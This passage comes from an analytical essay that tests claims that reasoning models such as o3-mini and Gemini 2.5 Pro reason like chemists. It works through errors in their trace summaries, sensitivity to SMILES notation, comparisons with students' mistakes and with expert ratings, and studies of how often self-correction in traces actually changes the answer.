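The summary describes subtracting the scores of molecules that differ in only one halogen, and it gives $y_{Br} - y_F = 199$ as a result. That is the difference between the first two scores, but those molecules differ at both Y and Z. The correct value follows from two other subtractions, 634 − 279 and 539 − 522:

$$(x_F - x_{Br}) + (y_{Br} - y_F) = 355$$
$$(x_F - x_{Br}) - (y_{Br} - y_F) = 17$$

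Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $y_{Br} - y_F = 169$. If the model had used 199 instead, it would have got 546 or 606 for the unknown molecule, depending on which equation it combined this value with. It answered 576, which is correct. The model may have fixed the mistake later in the raw trace, or the summariser may have introduced it. Either way, the calculation in the summary did not produce the answer.

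One of the printed excerpts, from an atom-mapping question, accompanies a wrong answer. Runcie and colleagues point to its good strategy, in which o3-mini starts with a coarse description of the molecule and then uses distinctive atoms as anchors. But the summary mistakes a pyridine ring, which has a nitrogen in place of one carbon, for a benzene ring. The model's answer went around this ring in the wrong direction and matched the nitrogen with a carbon. The model had missed that the nitrogen was the best anchor in the ring, and a reader could easily overlook this error because the text sounds so methodical.

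### From the excerpts to "reasons like a chemist"

These excerpts show that the models reason like chemists only if the excerpts are typical, the summaries keep what matters in the raw traces, the reasoning in them resembles that of chemists in particular, and the text describes how the models reached their answers.

The excerpts are probably not typical. Gemini's long summary belongs to one of the ten larger molecules it got right, and the paper prints none for the 40 it got wrong. If those summaries also begin with the degree of unsaturation and a sensible list of fragments, then a summary that reads like a chemist's is weak evidence that the model solved the problem. The o3-mini excerpts are summaries that ChatGPT displayed when the researchers entered the questions by hand, not outputs from the scored runs. The researchers have published the outputs of the scored runs, so someone could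 give readers a random sample of successes and failures with the answers removed.

Readers of the paper can't check whether the summaries preserve what matters in the raw traces. The paper includes no excerpts from DeepSeek R1, although the researchers had its raw traces. The Free-Wilson and SMILES errors suggest that a summary can differ from the raw trace in details that determine the answer.

Showing that the traces resemble chemists' writing in particular would require comparing them with other people's writing as well. Runcie and colleagues judged the excerpts by their own knowledge of chemistry. They did not record chemists solving the same problems, include control texts, or ask raters to judge texts without knowing who wrote them. The steps in Gemini's summary follow a routine order that students and textbooks also use. A fair test would mix model traces with chemists' notes, students'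 notes and worked solutions, all in the same format.

The researchers warn that traces are imperfect and "may not describe the true method" that produced the answers. They treat the excerpts as an indication of the reasoning, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that such excerpts can establish little.

The excerpts resemble a chemist's reasoning in wording and, for much of the way, in the order of steps. They also contain intermediate results that are correct and hard to get by luck, such as the three HMBC links. The paper concludes, more boldly, that the models have the capacity to "think" about molecules instead of "just talking about them superficially". That may be right, but most of the support for it comes from the scores, because a model can't guess a structure with 25 non-hydrogen atoms, whatever its summary looks like.

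### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Errors can be compared without relying on anyone's impression of a text. In *NMR-Challenge for LLMs*, Sharlin, Agbere and colleagues gave seven models 115 problems from a website where students practise structure elucidation, with the spectra written as lists of peaks. The website has collected over a million submissions. The models had to answer with a name instead of a SMILES string, so that a model that had identified the molecule wouldn't fail for writing the string incorrectly.

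The researchers also tested 140 undergraduates with about two months of NMR experience. Given the same information as the students, o1 solved 79% of the problems, o3-mini 72% and GPT-4o about 29%. The best quarter of the students did better than GPT-4o, but o1 beat them by 13 percentage points on easy problems, 14 on moderate ones and 19 on hard ones. The researchers chose the best quarter by their scores on these same problems, which partly reflect luck, so o1's real lead over these students may be larger.

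For the comparison of errors, the researchers used the website's much larger set of answers. They pooled 20 runs per problem for GPT-4o and 15 for o1, and looked at each model's most common wrong answer:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in every run (average human success) | 17 (80%) | 68 (57%) |
| Problems solved in no run (average human success) | 36 (39%) | 7 (35%) |
| Most common wrong answer has the wrong formula | 60 | 7 |
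| Most common wrong answer has the right formula | 38 | 40 |
| – and matches the most common human error | 8 | 13 |
| – and matches the second to fifth most common human error | 18 | 11 |
| – and is a rarer human error | 10 | 12 |
| – and no human ever submitted it | 2 | 2 |
| – and is chemically impossible | 0 | 2 |

People and models thus tend to find the same problems hard. That isn't surprising, since some molecules are more complicated than others, and the problems that o1 never solved are too few to conclude much from. The overlap in their wrong answers is more interesting. In 40 cases, o1's most common error had the right formula, and in 24 of those it was also among the five most common human errors. Like people, the models often put a group at the wrong position on a benzene ring or attached an ester the wrong way round.

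For some problems, we would expect nearly all of this overlap from any solver that respects the formula. Bromophenol, a benzene ring with a bromine and an OH group, has only three versions, which differ in the position of the bromine. Someone who gets everything about 2-bromophenol right except the position must answer 3-bromophenol or 4-bromophenol. People most often answered 4-bromophenol, as did GPT-4o, and o1 answered 3-bromophenol, the second most common human error. Measuring the overlap properly would require a baseline, such as a program that picks at random among the structures that nearly fit the spectrum. Sharlin and colleagues themselves point out that models and people could reason differently and still produce similar answers if a few hypotheses are much more likely than the rest.

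The comparison also leaves out the errors most likely to distinguish models from people. Answers with the wrong formula make up 60 of GPT-4o's 98 most common wrong answers, but the website doesn't store people's submissions with the wrong formula, so the researchers couldn't compare the two. People also draw their structures in a tool that gives them feedback on impossible ones, while a model gets no such feedback if it names a molecule with five bonds to a carbon.

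GPT-4o's errors matched one of the top five human errors in 26 of 38 cases, a slightly higher share than o1's. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, though most of the prompts told it to work step by step. The overlap therefore doesn't seem to require the long traces that readers find chemist-like. The people on the website were students, so if o1 shares their typical mistakes, that is evidence that it resembles a student. Showing that it resembles an expert would require comparing its errors with those of experienced spectroscopists.

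The same study also tested, on a small scale, whether an expert's procedure helps. Some prompts told the models to identify fragments, rank hypotheses and check them against the formula, and others included about a page of NMR knowledge from a human expert. Neither kind of prompt consistently improved the results. The models may already have had this information, or they may not have used it. GPT-4o, at least, often gave answers with the wrong formula although the researchers had asked it to check.

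### Expert ratings

A more direct approach is to have experts rate the reasoning of models and chemists. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025) did this in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. They trained it further on about 31,000 examples of molecular properties and reactions, then tested it on designing molecules and planning how to make them. Professional medicinal chemists answered the same queries. Five raters scored the outputs from 1 to 5, first knowing the source of each output, then scoring a different set without knowing the sources.

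| | Trained model, source known | Chemists, source known | Trained model, blind | Chemists, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Synthetic feasibility | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Chemical creativity | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning quality | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

In the blind comparison, the raters preferred the chemists' output 57% of the time. The difference in reasoning quality was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), and the researchers conclude that the model is practically on par with human experts there. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference, especially with only five raters.

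The raters' backgrounds are a bigger problem. The results section calls them medicinal chemists, but the methods section lists one chemist in research and quality assurance, one computational chemist and three pharmacists who work in regulatory affairs and quality assurance. They are qualified, but most of them don't plan long syntheses for a living. The paper has other inconsistencies. For example, it gives the model's size as 48 GB but its peak memory use at full precision as 29.1 GB. It would be unwise to rely on differences of a tenth of a point in the ratings.

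The raters judged reasoning quality, which the paper defines as "Logical coherence and depth of explanation", and this is close to judging whether a text is plausible. After further training, the model's traces also contained 3.7 times as many specialised chemical terms, which may have impressed the raters. A chemist's written reply to a query isn't a record of how the chemist solved it either, so the study compares two kinds of explanation.

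Even so, in the blind comparison the model nearly matched the chemists on reasoning quality but fell behind on accuracy and feasibility. This difference is hard to dismiss because the same raters scored the same outputs on all three. The gap between reasoning and accuracy is wider for Magistral Small before its chemistry training. The raters, who knew the source, gave that version 3.2 for reasoning quality but only 2.5 for scientific accuracy, and about half of the structures it generated were chemically valid. They praised its clear, step-by-step approach, but one complaint was that it "Proposes elegant but impossible routes."

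## Switching between notations

Kozma and Russell found that chemists were much better than beginners at turning one representation into another. Reasoning traces switch notation all the time, which is part of why they read like a chemist's notes. Runcie and colleagues describe o3-mini as using SMILES strings, IUPAC names, structural formulae, atom numbers and chemical language "interchangeably" in one ChemIQ excerpt. But one of the names in that excerpt refers to a different molecule, so it isn't interchangeable with the other notations.

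### The wrong name in the click reaction

The question is what phenyl azide and the alkyne `C#CCCCl` form when copper ions are present. Phenyl azide is a benzene ring that carries a chain of three nitrogens. In this reaction, known as a click reaction, the three nitrogens and the two triple-bonded carbons join into a five-membered ring, a triazole. The benzene ring stays on the nitrogen at position 1. The alkyne's CH₂–CH₂–Cl group doesn't react, and with copper it ends up on the carbon at position 4.

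In the summary of its reasoning, o3-mini identifies the azide and the reaction correctly. It first names the alkyne "1-chloro-4-pentyn-3", which isn't a complete name and implies five carbons, perhaps because the model counted the C in Cl. It then notes that the triple bond joins the first two carbons, and gives "3-chlorobut-1-yne" as the correct name. Runcie and colleagues describe this as a mistake that the model checked and resolved. The new name has the right number of carbons but puts the chlorine on the wrong one. An earlier version of their paper has the same name, so the error didn't come from a revision.

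| | Molecule in the question | Molecule that the summary names |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 4-chlorobut-1-yne | 3-chlorobut-1-yne |
| SMILES | `C#CCCCl` | `C#CC(C)Cl` |
| Group next to the triple bond | CH₂–CH₂–Cl | CHCl–CH₃ |
| Product of the click reaction | `c1ccccc1n2nnc(CCCl)c2` | `c1ccccc1n2nnc(C(C)Cl)c2` |

The model answered `c1ccccc1[n]2nnc(CCCl)c2`, which is the right product. If it had relied on the name, it would have put the chlorine one carbon closer to the triazole. Counting atoms couldn't have caught that error, because both products have the formula C₁₀H₁₀ClN₃, so the name probably played no part in the answer. The model more likely worked from the string, since the side chain in its answer, `CCCl`, matches the last three atoms of the alkyne as written in the question.

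The paper leaves out some text just after the wrong name, and the raw trace may contain the correct name. The summary also calls the product "1-phenyl-4-(2-chloroethyl)-1,2,3-triazole". This name identifies the right molecule and comes before the final string, so the model may well have used it. Only an experiment on the raw trace could show whether it did.

### Changing the words, keeping the molecule

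The same summary calls the alkyne "a terminal alkyne with a chlorine substituent", which is true but describes 3-chlorobut-1-yne equally well, so the phrase only changes the wording and loses information. Turning `CCCl` into "2-chloroethyl" is a translation, because a chemist could draw the same group from either. A reader impressed by the number of notations in a trace gives equal credit to both, and to "3-chlorobut-1-yne".

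Translation can fail in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary for the large NMR problem paired a correct name with an invalid string, and ether0 has invented a name, "Quercetin-C".

A naming question in ChemIQ is a better example of translation. The molecule is `CCc1ccc(-c2nc(C)c(C(=O)Nc3ccc(NC(C)=O)cc3)s2)cc1`, and its central ring is a thiazole, with one sulfur and one nitrogen. In the summary, the model first places a benzene ring at position 1 of the thiazole and other groups on "carbon atoms 3 and 4". This makes no sense under IUPAC rules, which number the sulfur 1 and the nitrogen 3, but the positions are correct if the ring atoms are counted in the order they appear in the string. Later in the summary the groups are at 2, 4 and 5, which is correct under IUPAC rules, and the model's final name describes the right molecule. The summary doesn't explain the change, so a reader could easily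 mistake the early numbers for a blunder.

Software can check each translation in a trace by comparing the molecular graphs. A different test works without the trace: describe the same molecule in another notation, and see whether the solver gives the same answer. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations*, built a benchmark on this idea, on the principle that rigorous chemical reasoning should be "representation-invariant". If $s$ and $t$ are two descriptions of one molecule, and $f$ is the solver's answer, then

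$$f(s) = f(t)$$

Here the equals sign means the same number or the same molecule, even if the characters differ. A solver can pass this test and still be wrong, for instance if it misses the same ring every time.

### One molecule, two strings

Runcie and colleagues ran this kind of test within SMILES by asking four types of question with different strings for the same molecules. The table shows the share of correct answers at each model's highest setting, first with canonical strings and then with randomized ones.

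| Task | Questions per version | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 54 | 88.9% → 55.6% | 72.2% → 53.7% | 66.7% → 51.9% |
| Atom mapping | 92 | 62.0% → 50.0% | 53.3% → 39.1% | 56.5% → 52.2% |
| Naming drug-like molecules | 100 | 29.0% → 28.0% | 44.0% → 33.0% | 30.0% → 10.0% |
| Reaction products | 45 | 55.6% → 64.4% | 62.2% → 48.9% | 53.3% → 37.8% |

For atom mapping, the easier version uses "semi-canonical" strings, which start at a random atom and then follow the canonical rules. Two such strings often share long runs of characters, so a model can match many atoms without thinking about the molecule. (The paper's text still gives 69% and 52% for o3-mini here, the figures from the earlier version.)

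The shortest-path result is the most interesting because the paper also prints an excerpt in which o3-mini appears to search the molecular graph. The question marks two positions with asterisks:

`*c1cccc2c1sc1c(C)nn(C(C(=O)NCc3ccc(F)cc3)C(*)C)c(=O)c12`

The path along the string from one asterisk to the other, skipping the side branches, is 14 bonds long. The ring digits add bonds between atoms that are far apart in the string, which allow shorter routes. The summary labels the atoms and lists a route of 10 bonds: D1, A2, A7, A8, A9, A10, A11, A12, B1, B2, D2. If the first asterisk counts as atom 1, this matches a real route past the sulfur atom, and the jump from A2 to A7 is the bond that closes the first ring. The summary then mentions a route of 9 bonds that uses ring closures but doesn't list its atoms. This route is also real and gives the correct answer. It goes from A7 back to A6,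 crosses to the last ring atom in the string and continues past the ring's carbonyl group.

This is much better evidence than a general remark about graphs, since a text that only imitated a search would be unlikely to list a real route with the right labels. A complete graph search, though, finds all the atoms one bond from the start, then all those two bonds away, and so on until it reaches the target. It uses only the bonds, so it gives the same result from any valid string. When o3-mini got the same 54 molecules as randomized strings, its correct answers fell from 48 to 30. The 95% intervals for its accuracy are about 80–97% and 42–69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

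Runcie and colleagues suspect that o3-mini used shortcuts, because the canonical strings always begin at one of the marks. The model may instead have searched the graph but made more mistakes when working out the bonds from randomized strings. It used about 15,700 tokens per question on those strings, compared with 10,300 on the canonical ones, which suggests that it was at least not applying a quick rule without noticing the difference. The published answers could help test the shortcut explanation, since a model relying on a shortcut should often give wrong answers equal to the distance along the string. Newer models may have less of this weakness, since Blopig reports that GPT-5 is substantially better at interpreting SMILES strings.

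### Crowded rings and simple reactions

The largest drop was on an extra set of naming questions. Runcie and colleagues made 30 molecules by attaching six different functional groups to a benzene ring, one at each position. At its highest setting, o3-mini named 83.3% of them correctly from canonical strings and 30.0% from randomized ones.

A smaller molecule shows how a randomized string can split up a group. `CC(=O)Nc1ccccc1` is a benzene ring with an acetamido group, whose atoms are written together at the start. `O=C(Nc1ccccc1)C` is the same molecule, but the benzene ring is written between the group's carbonyl carbon and its methyl carbon. With six groups on the ring, a randomized string can put most of the molecule between two parts of one group. A model that recognises groups as familiar runs of characters would then struggle. The way models split text can add to the problem. *What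 can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023), an early benchmark study, points out that tokens can cut a SMILES string into pieces that don't correspond to any part of the structure.

The results for rings with three halogens fit this explanation, because a halogen is a single atom and can't be split across a string. On these rings, o3-mini's score fell only from 100% to 90% for benzene and from 100% to 95% for pyridine, and it rose from 80% to 100% for isoxazole. Each type had only 20 molecules, so these differences could easily be noise.

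Reaction prediction is an exception to the general pattern, at least for o3-mini, whose score rose from 55.6% to 64.4% with randomized strings. That difference is four questions out of 45, and each figure has a margin of about 14 points, so the rise is too small to show that randomized strings help, but it is evidence against a large penalty in every task. One reason may be that most of each reactant comes through the reaction unchanged, so the model can copy those parts, as it seems to have done with `CCCl`, and the checking program accepts any valid string for the product. This can't fully explain the result, since Gemini and R1 lost 13 points or more on the same questions.

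### What a single run can't separate

On the 100 drug-like molecules, o3-mini named 29 from canonical strings and 28 from randomized ones, and 16 molecules were in both groups. If success with one string had nothing to do with success with the other, the expected overlap would be about 8:

$$100 \times 0.29 \times 0.28 \approx 8.1$$

The real overlap is twice that, so some molecules are easier for the model in both forms. Runcie and colleagues suggest that this depends more on which substructures a molecule contains than on its size.

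However, o3-mini named 41 molecules at least once, and 25 of those from only one of the two strings. The notation may not explain all 25, because a model can also give different answers to exactly the same question. Suppose that molecule $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of being named correctly, whichever string the model sees. The expected overlap between two runs is then the sum of $p_i^2$. If 51 molecules had a probability of 0.56 and the other 49 had a probability of 0, each run would name about 29 molecules, and about 16 would appear in both. These are almost exactly the observed numbers, even though the notation has no effect in this example.

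So the naming overlap can't show that o3-mini depends on the string until someone runs the canonical strings several times and measures how much those runs agree with each other. The drops on shortest paths and crowded benzene rings are more convincing because random variation between runs would not favour canonical strings so heavily.

### Names against strings

Yan and colleagues gave models the same molecules in two very different notations, SMILES strings and IUPAC names. The tasks included predicting reaction products, working back from a product to its starting materials, and predicting properties. State-of-the-art general models gave identical predictions from both notations in at most 1% of cases.

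This figure doesn't measure the effect of notation alone. There are far more wrong products than right ones, so a model that is usually wrong will rarely give the same answer twice, even from the same notation. The figure does show that these models were not often right from both notations, since two correct answers to a question with one accepted answer would agree. Yan and colleagues submitted the paper in April 2025, and newer models may do better.

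Yan and colleagues also tried to train the models to answer consistently across notations. The models' answers then agreed more often but were no more accurate, so consistent answers don't necessarily show that a model has understood the molecule. They conclude that consistency and accuracy are "orthogonal properties", which is slightly too strong, because a model that is always right must also be consistent.

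*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested some notation skills. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 50 short questions that each needed a single skill. The researchers averaged eight answers per question, which removes much of the noise that affects ChemIQ.

| Skill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Common name to IUPAC name | 44.5–78.8%, depending on the model |
| Common name to SMILES | 29.4–56.6%, depending on the model |
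| Predicting a property | About 90% for reasoning models, 76% for others |

The models thus gave a good deal of correct information about compounds whose structures they often couldn't write down. Many true statements about a compound's behaviour in a trace are therefore weak evidence that the model has the structure right.

But these questions test memory as well as translation. An IUPAC name spells out a structure, but a common name such as quinine doesn't, so the model has to recall the structure. Hu and colleagues report that experts and software can answer nearly all of these questions correctly, and note that the answers are in chemical databases. Without a database, a chemist might not remember quinine's structure either.

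On ChemInsight's harder set of 203 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.8% and human experts (chemistry majors at leading universities) scored 36.3%. Hu and colleagues call SMILES the main bottleneck, because differences in SMILES performance account for about 82% of the variance in overall scores. But questions that involve generating a structure carry 172 of the 262 points, so they would largely determine the overall score whatever made them difficult. A model that misunderstands a reaction will also write the wrong string, so errors on these questions don't necessarily reflect trouble with SMILES itself.

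### Chemists have favourite notations too

One could argue that none of this distinguishes models from people, since many chemists would also miscount the bonds in a randomized SMILES string. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models* (2025), the ChemBench paper, illustrates its method with an NMR question shown once with a drawing and once with a SMILES string, and chemists would surely choose the version with the drawing.

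The reply is right that a lower score in an awkward notation doesn't show that a model reasons unlike a chemist, and that Runcie and colleagues didn't give chemists the same strings. But a chemist who gets an awkward string can draw the molecule. She may make a mistake in the drawing, but if the drawing is right, the crowded benzene ring is no harder to name than it would be from the easier string. o3-mini could have done something similar by writing out every atom and bond in its trace. The shortest-path excerpt suggests that it sometimes does, but its scores suggest that it doesn't do so reliably. A useful experiment would give chemists both versions of the shortest-path questions, with pencil and paper, and compare the drop in their scores with o3-mini's.

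The reply also supports only the claim that the models resemble chemists. Someone who pastes a string from a database into a model needs the right answer whichever string the database uses.

### What a change of notation can do for a model

Changing notation can help a model in the same way that a drawing helps a chemist, by making different facts explicit. A SMILES string marks ring closures with pairs of digits, whereas a list of bonds states every bond, so the model can look up an atom's neighbours without decoding the string again. A molecular formula gives the number of atoms of each element, which the model can use as a check. A name such as "2-chloroethyl" uses words that also occur in textbooks and papers, which may help the model draw on what it learned about such groups.

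Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, found a similar pattern. They tested 16 models on eight tasks with nine notations, and no notation was best everywhere. Formats that describe molecules in explicit, structured text, such as CML (Chemical Markup Language), did best on tasks about structure. IUPAC names did best on tasks about meaning, and were the best notation for all 16 models when the task was to find the molecule that fits a description. They report that SMILES was rarely the best, despite being so common in training data.

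Names, however, become very unwieldy for complicated molecules. *LAUGHS* proposes a notation that divides a molecule into named groups and arranges them in a tree. Counting only valid outputs, a model asked to edit a molecule at a given site was exactly right 91.4% of the time in this notation, much more often than in the other notations.

In these studies the researchers chose the notation. A model that changes notation in its own trace has to do the translation itself, and may get it wrong. Suppose that it solves a problem with probability $p$ from the original notation and $q$ from a better one, and that it translates correctly with probability $t$. If it then works only from the translation, and a wrong translation always leads to a wrong answer, translating helps only when

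$$tq > p, \quad \text{or} \quad t > \frac{p}{q}$$

On the shortest-path task, o3-mini scored $p = 0.556$ with randomized strings and $q = 0.889$ with canonical ones. Rewriting a randomized string in canonical form would therefore be worthwhile only if the model did it correctly more than 63% of the time. A model that names 29% of drug-like molecules correctly usually shouldn't work only from its own IUPAC names.

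The original string stays in the input after a model translates it, so the model can use the name to recall a reaction and then go back to the string for the exact atoms. That would explain how o3-mini called the alkyne 3-chlorobut-1-yne and still put the chlorine in the right place.

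## Self-correction in traces

In the click reaction, o3-mini replaced one wrong name for the alkyne with another, but Runcie and colleagues counted the mistake as resolved. Passages like this make a trace read much more like a person at work. To decide whether a model has corrected itself, a reader has to look at what changed and why.

### What counts as a correction

Self-correction involves three things, any of which can occur without the others:

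- The trace contains an error.
- The text says what is wrong.
- The change improves what follows.

Renaming the alkyne did not improve the trace. A model can also drop an error without identifying it, so that the rest of the trace improves but the error is never explained.

Some passages sound like corrections although there was no error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary for the large NMR problem includes "Let's re-evaluate", but only restates the formula and the 12 degrees of unsaturation, both of which were already correct. A model may also recount the atoms of a structure it has already settled on, which confirms the answer. Ruling out an option doesn't imply an earlier mistake either. For example, a chemist may list an amide and an ester as candidates, then rule out the ester because the formula has only one oxygen.

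### Eleven of fourteen hydrogens

One of ChemIQ's smaller NMR problems shows how easily a reader can see a correction that isn't in the text. The formula is C₆H₁₄N₂O, which has one degree of unsaturation, and a carbon signal at 179.7 ppm suggests a carbonyl group. A carboxylic acid would need two oxygens, so an amide is the obvious candidate. The answer is `CC(=O)NCCCCN`, or N-acetyl-1,4-diaminobutane, and it accounts for the proton spectrum as follows:

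| Signal (ppm) | Hydrogens | Where they are in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40–1.64 | 4 | The two middle CH₂ groups |
| 1.86 | 3 | The CH₃ group next to the carbonyl |
| 2.63 | 2 | The CH₂ group next to the NH₂ |
| 3.17 | 2 | The CH₂ group next to the amide nitrogen |
| No signal | 3 | One on the amide nitrogen, two in the NH₂ |

In its summary, o3-mini first writes that the carbonyl signal suggests "it's likely an acid", which would be a reasonable guess from the signal alone. It then states that the molecule has only one oxygen but still lists "a carboxylic acid or amide" as the options, which is an error because a carboxylic acid has two oxygens. It next rules out guanidine because it "doesn't fit the formula". This is correct, since a guanidine group has three nitrogens, but the model hadn't proposed one earlier in the excerpt. The following paragraph mentions an acetamide, and the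 acid never comes up again.

Runcie and colleagues report that the model proposed a carboxylic acid and then found it inconsistent with the formula. The printed text shows the model dropping the acid but doesn't state what was wrong with it. A chemist knows why the acid is wrong and can see that the model dropped it, so they can easily read the missing step into the sentence about guanidine. The raw trace may well contain that step, or the summariser may have written "guanidine" by mistake.

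The passage about hydrogens is better. The model adds up the proton signals, gets 11 hydrogens where the formula requires 14, and suggests that the other three are exchangeable N–H protons, which swap with hydrogens in the solvent. This is good reasoning, and Gemini's summary for the larger molecule lacked this step. But the model was explaining a gap between the spectrum and the formula rather than fixing its own mistake, so this isn't self-correction.

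Near the end, the model checks that its structure has the right number of atoms of each element, but any isomer would pass that check. For example, `CNC(=O)CCCCN` has the same formula, also has three N–H hydrogens, and should give signals with the same areas. The positions of the signals rule it out, since a CH₃ group on an amide nitrogen should appear at around 2.7 ppm instead of 1.86. The summary assigns the signal at 1.86 to the acetyl group, but it then matches the signals at 2.63 and 3.17 to CH₂ groups "adjacent to nitrogen and a carbonyl". Read literally, that description fits the wrong isomer better than the answer.

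Counting words that signal revision wouldn't solve the problem. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed list of phrases that includes "wait", "instead of" and "reconsidering". In o3-mini's excerpt, the list would catch only "reconsidering", just before the right answer, and would miss the switch from acid to acetamide. The list also includes "reverse", so a remark about a reverse reaction would count as a revision. The paper notes that nobody has yet compared the list with hand labels, so it uses the counts only to compare conditions.

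*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) gives a stricter rule to the language model that labels its traces. A passage counts as self-correction only if it updates or abandons an earlier hypothesis, and a contrast word counts only if it marks an actual correction. The rejection of guanidine would not count under this rule. But even this rule doesn't require the old hypothesis to be wrong or the new one to be better.

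### How often reflection changes the answer

Most evidence about reasoning models in general comes from mathematics, where software can check every answer a model considers. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of problems. A language model marked each place where a trace reached a candidate answer, and people judged 94% of 426 sampled marks correct. The paper defines reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

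More than 90% of reflections either stayed correct or repeated the same wrong answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a detector found a candidate answer. The model then averaged 80.9% correct, compared with 84.7% when it could continue. Continuing therefore fixed a net four of about 19 wrong answers in every 100, or roughly a fifth. The true share may be lower, since the detector could have stopped some traces too early.

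Training on more examples of successful correction did not make two models better at correcting their errors. The share of training traces containing a successful correction ranged from 0% to 100%, but the probability that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend.

This method can't detect corrections that happen before the first candidate answer. In the C₆H₁₄N₂O excerpt, the only complete structure appears near the end, so the method would count the corrections involving the acid and the missing hydrogens as ordinary forward reasoning.

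*ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines these intermediate steps and provides some of the best evidence that corrections can improve them. Where a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps also contributed to a correct final answer more often than the originals did, 20% of the time compared with 5%. In one example, a model gives the mass of an OCH₂CH₃ group as 31, which is the mass of an OCH₃ group. It then writes "Wait", correctly recalculates the mass as 45, and uses the new figure to choose an answer.

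### Changing course and getting it right

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, the largest study of changes of approach within a trace, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that these changes usually accompany wrong answers. They trained small models with the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, and collected over a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o identified a change of approach in about 6.3% of the traces. The smallest model was right in 2.6% of its traces with a change and 16.4% of those without one.

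Most of that gap comes from pooling three very different tasks:

| Task | Traces with a change of approach | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the traces with a change of course came from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved. In mathematics, the gap is 18 points, but it shrinks to about 8 after adjusting for differences between problems. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when an attempt is already going badly.

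The timing of self-correction also seems to matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. Traces with a single, early repair often still reached the right answer, while wrong answers more often came with serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late in the trace.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then made the models reconsider. They posed each question a second time, with an added sentence that begins "Wait, we need to reconsider." On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. If the models had merely tried again at random, these two numbers should have been about equal, so the added sentence did help.

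It didn't help by making the models good at telling right answers from wrong ones, though. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first attempt, $r$ the share of wrong answers that reconsidering repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

$$(1 - a)\,r - a\,s$$

In this experiment, $r$ and $s$ were both about 23%. Accuracy rose only because the models started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At these rates, a model that was right 85% of the time would lose about 16 percentage points of accuracy by reconsidering its answers.

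*REIN* (2026), a training method for reflection, produced much more selective corrections. Its model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The tasks differ, so the correction rates aren't comparable, but a model that spoils so few right answers must be responding to something that distinguishes them from wrong ones.

Models may also be able to correct more errors than they normally do. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), asking for richer reflection fixed 69.3% of the cases in which a model had failed to correct itself. Because that figure covers only failures, it doesn't show how many right answers the same request would make wrong.

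### Deleting or altering the text

Models may not need to generate words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" when they reason. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that prevents a model from generating these words, and reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. But a model can still correct an error without these words, so the result does not show that self-correction is unnecessary.

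Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered the content of individual steps. They made small changes to the numbers in a step, asked the model to answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, in case the earlier steps already contained the same information. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

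$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

The researchers call a step decorative if altering it changes the probability by at most half a percentage point on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those from the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces.

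Some of the decorative steps were checks. In some cases, the earlier steps contained altered numbers and the model gave the wrong answer even though the check that followed was correct. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations to make it use the check, it gave the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. A model may therefore not have used a correct check that appears in its trace.

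A useful step can still get a low score. The model has to answer straight after the altered step, so the test can miss a check whose main effect is to start a new line of reasoning. Changing numbers also wouldn't test a statement such as "this carbon belongs to an amide".

### Whether the answer was already settled

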